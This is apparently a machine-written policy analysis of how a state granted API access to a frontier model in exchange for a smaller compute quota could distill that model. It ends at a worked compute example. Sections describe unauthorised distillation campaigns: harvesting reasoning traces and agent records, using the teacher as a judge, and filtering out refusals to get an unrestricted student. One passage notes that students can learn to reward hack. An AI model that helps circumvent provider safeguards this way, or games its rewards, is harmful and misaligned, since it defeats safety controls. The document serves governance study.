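# Distillation Risk When Frontier Model Access Is Offered in Return for a Smaller Compute Quota

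## Compute quotas, model access as compensation, and the distillation problem

A compute quota is a limit, set by an agreement between states, on how much computing power each state may use for artificial intelligence in a given period. No such agreement exists, but researchers have sketched treaties that would restrict the training of the most powerful AI models. One recurring idea is to win over states that would otherwise lose out by letting them use leading models built elsewhere. However, a state with this access can save a model's answers and train a domestic model on them, a practice called distillation. This may let it recover some of the capability that it would otherwise lose by accepting a smaller quota.

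### The basic terms

Compute is the work that chips do to train or run an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, such as 3.1 × 2.4. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. One chip doing $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would take more than 600 years to do that much work. Ten thousand such chips would take about three weeks if they never idled.

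That cost arises during training, when the developer's computers process a huge body of text and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts the text well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to translate a contract. One reply costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but replies to millions of users add up, and Belfield says that both training and large-scale inference require advanced chips.

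Firms commonly use the leading models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send a query over a network and get an answer back. A hospital might send a discharge letter and receive a summary. The model's weights stay on the provider's machines.

Suppose an agreement sets a quota of a million chips of the kind just described for one state and a hundred thousand for another. Running all year, the first state's chips could perform about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP and the second state's about $3 \times 10^{27}$. In 2024, Belfield expected the largest training runs to reach between $10^{27}$ and $10^{28}$ FLOP around 2028. Using all its chips, the first state could finish a run at the upper end of that range in just under four months. The second would need more than three years, and by then the model would be out of date.

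In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). One example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published by The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation itself is legal, and developers in many countries practise it. The dispute is over distilling a model without its owner's permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict it unless the company agrees. Distillation that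 the teacher's owner forbids is called unauthorised distillation, and companies also call it a distillation attack.

### The bargain

Suppose the two states in the example sign their agreement. The provider state, which has a million chips, is home to the companies that run the leading model. The recipient state has accepted a tenth as many chips and wants something in return. The provider state therefore makes a model-access offer, promising that the recipient's ministries, firms and universities may query the leading model, perhaps at a reduced price or with a guaranteed volume.

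A simple formula shows why a recipient might take it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance $p$ as a function of the compute budget $b$ that went into training it:

$$p = f(b)$$

Here $f$ is the quality of the available algorithms, which improves over time. A quota caps $b$ and so caps $p$ at any given moment, but the cap on $p$ rises as better algorithms get more out of the same budget. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The provider's models improve for the same reason, so the quota keeps the recipient some distance behind the leader.

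Pilz and colleagues first assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They then drop this assumption because APIs give actors with little compute access to capabilities they could not otherwise reach. Under the offer, the recipient can use a model with performance $f(b_{\text{provider}})$, even though it can build only $f(b_{\text{recipient}})$. The queries run on the provider's chips, so the recipient's own quota stays free for other work unless the agreement charges the queries to it.

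The provider also has reason to like the arrangement, because its companies keep the weights and can charge for use, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives all of that up, and Pilz and colleagues call the resulting spread irreversible. API access looks like a way to share a model's benefits while keeping control of it.

The objection is that the recipient can store the model's answers, which carry some of the capability that the provider's compute bought, and train on them. A former Alibaba engineer described the attraction to Reuters as getting repeated use from one expensive query: the American model solves a hard problem once, and the Chinese team keeps the solution and trains a local system around it. In terms of the formula, good examples from a stronger model raise $f$ for the recipient, so the same capped budget yields a better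 model than the quota's drafters expected. That model runs on the recipient's own machines, so the provider cannot switch it off. It may lack the provider's safeguards, and the recipient can keep using it after the agreement ends. At worst, the access offered as compensation cancels the effect of the smaller quota.

This shows that a route exists, but not how much capability a recipient could gain through it. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but it can preserve selected skills in smaller systems that cost less to run. The risk depends heavily on which skills those are. A competent small model for breaking into computer networks is more worrying than one for scheduling factory work, which probably threatens nobody.

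The purpose of the quota also matters, and proposals are often vague about it. If the signatories want to keep dangerous capabilities out of certain hands, the harm of distillation lies mainly in producing a copy without the provider's safeguards, since API access already lets the recipient use a powerful model subject to them. If they instead want to stop the recipient from becoming an independent frontier developer, any lasting gain in the recipient's own models counts against the deal, even in harmless skills. A provider state that has not decided between these aims will find it hard to say how much distillation is too much.

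### Published proposals

Published proposals contain most of the parts of this bargain but seldom combine them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate any single training run above a certain amount of compute. The threshold is $10^{21}$ FLOP in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, $10^{23}$ in Tolga Bilge's, $10^{24}$ in one by Robert Trager and others, and $10^{25}$ in that of the campaign group PauseAI. Unlike a quota, such a threshold would not limit a state's total compute, because the state could carry out any number of runs just below it.

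Several of these schemes nonetheless raise the same access problem. Bilge would reserve all models above $10^{23}$ FLOP for one joint international laboratory, and another proposal, by Miotti and Wasil, would do so above $10^{24}$. Every signatory would then have a frontier quota of zero outside the laboratory and would want to know the terms on which it could use the laboratory's models.

Scholefield and colleagues list sharing AI resources and technology among the incentives that could draw in states away from the forefront of development. They also cite a 2025 paper on international benefit sharing, by Claire Dennis and others for the Centre for the Governance of AI, for the point that leading states might favour such sharing because it could enlarge their share of the world market. That gives the provider a commercial motive to offer access, and perhaps to avoid looking too hard at what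 large customers do with the answers.

The closest proposal to the full trade is in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which sketches a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them. Access to the Collaborative's technology could be an incentive for states to join a regime with obligations such as stricter domestic regulation or limits on military AI. If the obligation were a compute quota instead, this would be the model-access offer. The paper calls this use of the Collaborative speculative and notes that a body that spreads access widely may also spread dangerous technology. A footnote adds that widely deployed models may be hard to protect from imitation.

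Their most direct statement on distillation is in a different proposal, for an international laboratory of safety researchers. They warn that people with access to advanced models there might "clone the model via access to its outputs", and cite Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers released in 2023. Their remedies are restricted membership, separate compartments for sensitive information, structured access to the models and internal review. These suit a joint project with a small group of scientists whom an institution can vet. A whole state with a treaty right to query a model is a harder case, because the provider cannot choose the users one by one and the government that might police them has an interest in the copying.

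Ho and colleagues also point out that companies already restrict API access to prevent imitation, and that those restrictions can rule out socially valuable uses. When a company offers access in exchange for a smaller compute quota, each limit that makes distillation harder also reduces what the recipient gets for giving up chips.

Belfield gives the most detail on how access would work in practice. He proposes a project led by the United States, with its allies and leading Western companies as partners, to train frontier models on a shared cluster. The project could run a model itself and offer central API access to users in the participating countries, which Belfield thinks would improve information security and lower the risk of theft or misuse. Alternatively, it could transfer the weights to licensed public or private bodies in each country, which would adapt the model to local needs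 and offer API access there. Local hosting would make responses quicker and use machines more efficiently. Belfield compares transferring the weights to shipping low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion.

His inspectors would look for copying of the weights and for some kinds of further training that might give the model dangerous capabilities. The paper does not discuss training student models on the model's answers, a risk that looks worse with local hosting than with the central API. A central provider can at least count each customer's queries. If a licensed body runs the model on servers inside the recipient state, the queries never reach the provider, and only the recipient state's own licensee keeps a record of them.

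Belfield's project is for allies, and he does not present model access as payment for a smaller compute quota, but a later phase of the plan comes close to that exchange. Chip makers would sell their most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually only, to the joint project, and previous-generation chips would go to licensed bodies in the participating states. Developers outside the project could still train smaller models. The participants would therefore face a limit on frontier compute but have access to the project's models. Belfield expects unequal access even among allies, with the United States getting the most. He would exclude China and other adversaries entirely because he judges the risk of espionage and theft unacceptable.

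Another of his proposals, the Secure Chips Agreement, reverses the exchange. States that accept international safeguards on AI development would earn the right to import advanced chips in large quantities, and other states would not. Compute is the reward there, whereas in the model-access offer it is what the recipient gives up. The comparison helps in judging how bad distillation would be, because a provider that offers chips gives the recipient the capacity to train a frontier model outright. Access to a model's answers gives the recipient less than that, though how much less is disputed.

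### Where matters stand in November 2026

The United States currently restricts China's compute unilaterally and gives it nothing in exchange. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. According to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, the new rules also target a large grey market in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Beijing has promised to retaliate, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* reports.

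At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation, saying that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official who spoke to Reuters. On 23 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. In September the US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of such distillation.

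Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output for training begins. The drafters of a model-access offer would have to answer the same question. It has no obvious answer, because a university using a model for research and one using it to collect training data may send identical queries.

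Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for the third time that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, held in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed at the leaders' closed-door session to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* recounts that earlier meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September, had produced agreements on tariffs and on better communication about AI risks. The reporting from Shenzhen gives no sign that the leaders discussed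 model access or distillation, though they could have discussed either during their hour of private conversation. They expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

Trump's position makes a negotiated quota unlikely for now, since a treaty limiting national AI compute is clearly something he opposes. China is offering a different kind of access. Xi warned in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. These would give developing countries an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. A state that can download a good open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may run and modify, gives up less by refusing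 an American offer of API access. It also has less reason to accept tight limits on how it uses the outputs.

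## How a model's answers are used to train another model

How much a recipient gains by training on the teacher model's saved answers depends on what its developers asked for, which answers they kept and how good their own model already was. Researchers have measured most of these effects in laboratory experiments since 2015. For two newer techniques, training on agents' records and using the teacher as a judge, the main public evidence is Anthropic's description of covert campaigns against its own models. It shows what developers collected but not how much it helped them.

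### From full probabilities to plain text

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) took up an earlier idea of Rich Caruana's and named it distillation. They wanted to transfer what a large neural network had learned to one small enough to serve many users with little compute. A network that classifies images gives a probability to every possible label, and they saw that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. Given a picture of a BMW, for example, the network gives "garbage truck" a low probability and "carrot" a far lower one. A small network trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't receive this information.

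The network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label $i$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature $T$, which is normally 1, makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher gives a handwritten 2 scores of 10, 4 and 1 for the labels 2, 3 and 7. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%, so the student learns little from the wrong labels. At $T=5$ they are 68%, 21% and 11%, and the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

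The student then trains on a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; (1-\lambda)\log q_c^{(1)}$$

In the first term, $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ the student's, both at the raised temperature, and the term is smallest when they match. The second term is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the student gives the correct label $c$ a higher probability at a temperature of 1. The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the terms steady as $T$ changes, because the first term's gradients shrink as $1/T^2$. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the second term.

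"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" compares networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. On a standard test set, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained the ordinary way made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the small network's training data. It then answered "3" too rarely, but once this was corrected, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

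A language model does the same thing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every token that could come next. An API usually hides these probabilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, point out that an API customer cannot see the model's training data or architecture either. The customer gets text, which amounts to one random draw from the teacher's probabilities at each step. The student's developers have to treat that draw as the right answer and minimise

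$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the query, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's answer and $q$ is the probability that the student gives it after reading the query and the earlier tokens.

With unlimited sampled answers, this loss would have the same minimum as matching the full probabilities, because its average over the teacher's answers equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. With few answers, it is a much noisier signal. If the teacher's probabilities for the next word are 68%, 21% and 11%, one answer shows only which word was sampled. Repeating the query a hundred times would estimate the 21% to within about four points, but mostly only for the first word, because the answers soon diverge and no longer share a context. Repeating queries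 is therefore a poor substitute for seeing the probabilities, and developers usually do better to ask many different questions.

### The pipeline, step by step

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually complete record of the process on a small scale. The researchers wanted the simplest way to give an existing open-weight model strong reasoning skills.

In "s1: Simple test-time scaling", the researchers first gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from one large collection of mathematics problems on the web. The rest included science olympiad problems, standardised tests, 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral examinations in probability and 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms use in interviews. The researchers then sent each question through an API to the teacher model, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, and saved both its answer and its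 reasoning trace, the working that the model wrote out before answering.

The researchers first removed failed queries and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581 examples. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family then attempted the questions, and the researchers threw out any that either model could solve, which left 24,496. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from a second American company and not the teacher, graded the attempts and sorted the questions into fields. Finally, the researchers drew from 50 fields, favouring questions with long reasoning traces, until they had 1,000. The grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the final set correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

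The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset, and here it took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Finally, they scored the student, mainly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. A developer with more time could use the scores to find weak topics, write more tasks on them and query the teacher again.

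How the examples were selected seems to have mattered more than how many there were. A student trained on all 59,000 answers solved 16 of the 30 problems, one trained on the selected 1,000 solved 15, and one trained on 1,000 picked at random from the same answers solved 11. With so few problems, the difference between 15 and 16 is not statistically significant.

The researchers queried the teacher 59,029 times but trained the student on only 1,000 examples. A distiller could probably manage with far fewer queries, because the check with the Qwen models and the sorting by field used only the questions, and a distiller could do both before sending anything to the teacher. Only the preference for long traces depended on the teacher's output.

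Filtering need not be a choice between keeping an example and discarding it. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, give each example a weight

$$w(x,y) \propto \exp\big(\eta\, v(x,y)\big)$$

where $v(x,y)$ estimates how much a training step on that example would reduce the student's error on the task that its developers care about. With $\eta = 0$ all the examples count equally, and a larger $\eta$ concentrates training on the most useful ones. The researchers tried this on answers from teachers that deliberately distorted their output to hinder copying. On two sets of mathematics problems, weighting raised the students' accuracy by roughly half compared with training on everything equally. The students needed no further queries to the teacher for this.

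### Training on final answers

The first wave of imitation models, in early 2023, mostly trained on the teacher's finished replies. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues gathered roughly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output, including about 50,000 whole conversations. People had already posted all of these online, so the researchers did not have to query the model for this dataset. They used it to fine-tune three models of between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, varying the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

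Human raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the students' answers equal or better. But imitation did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge and coding, which have checkable answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on topics covered in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15% after imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

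The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without this training also used a list 13% of the time, and the student 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who lacked specialist knowledge or the time to check mistook fluent, well-organised errors for good answers.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten examples. Training on these pairs raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%. This is probably the more important half of the study for a quota, since a state that wants one particular skill does not have to copy everything else.

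The broader conclusion that imitation is a "false promise" should be read with some caution today, because the students began as weak models by current standards and their training data contained few worked solutions of the kind reasoning models now write out. Gudibande and colleagues also warned that more advanced methods might do better, such as using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning.

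### Training on reasoning traces

The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, which gives a model trained on it almost no information about how to solve the problem. A reasoning trace can contain thousands of tokens, and each one trains the model on some intermediate step, including false starts and checks.

In the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, training on 1,000 traces raised the student's score from 8 to 15 of the 30 AIME problems, and from 84% to 93% on a broader set of competition mathematics. They then raised its AIME score to 17 without further distillation, by appending the word "Wait" when it was about to stop reasoning so that it continued. Gemini, the teacher, solved 18. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a later version, s1.1, used traces from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 instead. Its makers describe it as better.

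DeepSeek had itself distilled R1 on a much larger scale. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company used about 800,000 samples of R1's output to fine-tune Qwen models and Meta's Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. About 600,000 of the samples were on reasoning problems, and the rest were on general tasks such as writing. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1.

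The 800-fold difference in data may not explain the whole 23-point gap between 72.6% and the 50% from 1,000 examples, because the two experiments had different teachers. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match the larger effort. DeepSeek was also copying its own model and had access to its traces, which makes R1 close to a best case for distillation from text.

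Commercial providers now commonly show users a summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the full trace. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on summaries from leading commercial models. Even students trained on unweighted summaries recovered what the researchers call "nontrivial" capability. So hiding the full trace probably reduces what a student learns but does not eliminate it.

### Training on records of agents at work

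An agent is a model that uses software tools, for example to open files, run code or search the web, and chooses its next action based on the results. A record of one session alternates between the model's actions and the tools' outputs, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Developers can train on this record with the same text loss, computed only over the model's own tokens, as Gudibande and colleagues did with chat conversations. The student then learns to choose actions but not to generate the tools' outputs.

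The record of an agent's work can teach a model things that an isolated answer cannot. When an agent writes a program, for example, the record includes the failed test, the agent's guess at the cause and the second attempt, as well as the finished code. Developers already use such records in ordinary training. LG trained EXAONE-4.0 on long tool-use sessions that included feedback from running the code, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*.

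Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. An agent also needs an environment with the right files and programs, which a teacher model can help build. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct software developers' working environments from transcripts of their sessions, and write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model.

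The exchanges developers chose to collect show what they thought was valuable, but not how much their student models gained. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation produced significant gains in agentic work and coding, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

### The teacher as judge

In the methods described so far, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In reinforcement learning the student writes its own attempts and something scores them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report on that model, sets out a common version. The student makes 16 attempts at each question, attempt $i$ receives a score $r_i$, and training uses

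$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

to decide how far to push. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. Each correct attempt gets $A_i \approx 1.73$ and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets about $-0.58$ and becomes less likely.

In mathematics and programming, a simple rule can score answers without a teacher, by comparing them with the known result or running the code against tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only such rules and raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. A judge matters more where no rule exists, as with essays, advice or long plans.

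DeepSeek's method for these cases shows how a developer could use a stronger outside model. DeepSeek showed its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, pairs of answers to the same question and asked which was better. It repeated each comparison four times with the order shuffled and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It used the remaining 66,000 pairs to train a separate reward model, which then scored the student's attempts. If a foreign teacher supplied the comparisons, the developer would need access to that teacher only while collecting them, and could then run the reward model domestically for as long as it wanted.

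Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had sent Claude answers to grade against a written list of criteria. In September it reported that another Chinese company, Zhipu, had used Claude to judge outputs, score and filter training data, write tasks and solutions, and set up tests. Tasks that come with tests are especially useful because a simple rule can score the student model's attempts without a judge.

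Unlike imitation, learning from a judge's scores can lead to reward hacking, where a heavily trained student tends to find answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek avoided model-based scores for reasoning tasks for this reason. In the last stage of R1's training, it used preference-based scores only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. But a judge may recognise a better answer than it could write, so a student that learns from its grades could in principle overtake its teacher on some tasks. Neither of Anthropic's accounts measures how far this happened.

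### What distillation cannot supply

Distillation works best on a model that is already good. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that 1,000 examples helped so much because they activated an ability the student already had. The student had probably seen a lot of reasoning in the trillions of tokens it was trained on during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) more firmly says that the result reveals this, but it presents the s1 model as its own work, so it adds no independent confirmation. The 2023 results fit the hypothesis fairly well. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students improved steadily with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

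This is partly reassuring in the case of a state under a compute quota, because a developer without a capable base model cannot make up for the lack of one with a few thousand good answers. But the state could start from an open-weight model instead of pretraining its own, as was done with the 1,000-example student.

The student also usually ends up below its teacher, even on the skill it was taught.

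| Experiment | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues, small network | Digit errors (lower is better) | 146 | 74 | 67 | 91% |
| Gudibande and colleagues, 7 billion parameters, targeted data | Natural Questions | 17% | 22% | 31% | 36% |
| Gudibande and colleagues, 13 billion parameters, targeted data | Natural Questions | 20% | 27% | 31% | 64% |
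| Gudibande and colleagues, 13 billion parameters, broad data | Natural Questions | 20% | 15% | 31% | none |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, without forced extra thinking | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and the AIME row is based on only 30 problems. Still, the two rows with targeted data show the effect of the base model quite clearly. The same 6,000 examples closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one.

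In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. In some runs, the student outperformed its teacher. They also measured a "capacity gap". A better teacher at first produces a better student, but beyond some point it produces a worse one, because the student can no longer imitate it. A recipient with a small model might therefore learn more from a moderately capable teacher than from the best one available.

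The same study compared distillation with ordinary training on the same resources. Ordinary training always caught up given enough compute. Distillation was more efficient only below a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students, and only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. A recipient of model access meets these conditions rather well, since its compute is limited and someone else has paid for the teacher. The real case is less favourable to distillation than the experiments, however, because the students in the study were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which an API customer usually does not see. The experiments also covered pretraining, whereas most copying through an API happens in later stages of training.

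Finally, what a student learns goes out of date. The 1,000-example model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME by 57% to 45%, but OpenAI's full o1 already scored 74%. To keep up by distillation, a developer has to collect answers from each new teacher. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model in the middle of one campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ending access would therefore cut the recipient off from the answers of the provider's later models, though its developers could go on improving the student with reinforcement learning on tasks that a rule can score.

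### Whether skills spread and safeguards disappear

Anthropic argues that copying a model's reasoning improves the student model even in areas that the collected answers hardly cover, because general reasoning affects performance on nearly every task. It says that a distilled model can help someone towards dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when its training data contain little about either. If this is right, a provider could not make an access offer safe just by refusing questions on dangerous subjects.

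The claim rests on Anthropic's own research, for which the company gives no method or results, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in governments treating distillation as a security threat. Published experiments give the claim some support. In the most striking case, a student learned to recognise handwritten 3s without any in its training data, but it was trained on the teacher's full probabilities, so every example carried some information about 3s. In the Muennighoff and colleagues experiment, training mostly on mathematics raised the student's score on doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from 49% to 57%. Some of the training questions came from the sciences, however, so this is only weak evidence that skills transfer to new subjects. The broad imitation data of 2023 are evidence against the claim, because training on them did not improve scores on tests unlike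 the data.

One way to reconcile these results is to separate reasoning from knowledge. A student that has learned to reason carefully could apply that skill to a question about viruses, but only with facts already in its base model. If that is right, Anthropic's claim is plausible for a strong base model and doubtful for a weak one. A fair test would train one copy of a student on the frontier model's answers and an identical copy on an equal number of answers from an open-weight model, with biology and hacking removed from both sets. The second copy would show how much of any gain came from extra practice at reasoning rather than from the frontier model in particular.

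In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and by September it was saying that safeguards do not transfer. This is clearly true of some safeguards. Providers run separate programs that block dangerous requests, and they can close a customer's account, but neither of these is in the text that a student model learns from.

Refusals that the teacher learned in training do appear in its answers, so a student can learn them. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to decline in the same way it did. They counted this as one of the benefits of imitation. The disagreement with Anthropic probably comes from the training data. The students' data was a wide mixture of public conversations that included refusals. A developer who asks only for code and mathematics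 will collect few refusals, and one who wants an unrestricted model can filter them out.

The student's developers can also add their own safeguards. DeepSeek, for example, trained a safety model for R1 on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The recipient therefore mainly determines whether a distilled model refuses dangerous requests.

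## What distillation costs in compute, set against a quota

Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's answers takes very little compute compared with pretraining the student. Generating the teacher's answers takes more compute than the fine-tuning, but under a model-access offer that happens on the provider's chips. A compute quota therefore does little to limit distillation itself, though it still limits much of what the recipient's developers would want to do before and after it.

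### Counting the operations

Most of a language model consists of large tables of weights. For each token, the chips multiply every active weight by an input value and add the result to a running total, so each weight costs two operations per token. Generating text therefore costs about

$$C_{\text{generate}} \approx 2\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model reads or writes.

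Training begins with the same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives its cost. For each table of weights, the chips calculate how the error changes with the weights and how it changes with the inputs, because the earlier layers need the second result for their own corrections. Each calculation costs as much as the forward pass, which brings the total to six operations per weight and token:

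$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6\,N\,D\,E$$

Here $E$ is the number of times the developers go through the data.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some blocks of weights, called experts, for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 18. *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates training compute, also counts only the active experts.

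DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives $6 \times 3.7\times10^{10} \times 1.48\times10^{13} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, the figure in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a somewhat different calculation and got $2.9\times10^{24}$ FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). That is a good match for the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, given how simple the formula is.

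It works less well for the later stages of training, partly because developers often go through a small dataset more than once. DeepSeek made two passes over R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). *m1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, reports five passes, a setting taken from the experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues.

Long texts take more compute than the formula gives because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others. Attention increases the compute by a fraction of roughly $T/8d$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens and $d$ is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. At a width of 8,192, attention adds about 8% for a text of 5,000 tokens and doubles the compute for one of 65,000 tokens.

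Running the teacher as an agent can greatly increase the compute it uses. A session of 100 steps that each add 500 tokens is 50,000 tokens long. If the provider's chips reprocessed the whole session at every step, they would process about 2.5 million tokens. Providers avoid most of this reprocessing by storing intermediate results between steps. The student trains on the 50,000 tokens either way.

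Reinforcement learning takes even more compute because the student generates its own attempts and then trains on them. Each token of an attempt takes $2N$ operations to generate and $6N$ to train on. With the 16 attempts per question that DeepSeek used, one question takes $16 \times 8 = 128$ operations per parameter for each token of answer length. Training once on a single saved answer of the same length takes 6, about a twentieth as much. Any judge that scores the attempts adds to the total.

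FLOP also don't convert to chip time at a fixed rate. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using $5.7\times10^{22}$ FLOP and about 250,000 GPU hours to train a model. Post-training took 1.6% of the hours but only 0.6% of the FLOP. The paper attributes this to hardware sitting idle during token-by-token generation, evaluations, small-batch work and chip synchronisation. A quota counted in chips would therefore constrain post-training more than one counted in FLOP.

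### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative assumptions. Suppose a recipient state accepts a strict quota of $10^{26}$ FLOP a year. About 3,200 chips running at $10^{15}$ operations a second all year would use it up. That is about a thirtieth of the hundred thousand chips the recipient had in the opening example.

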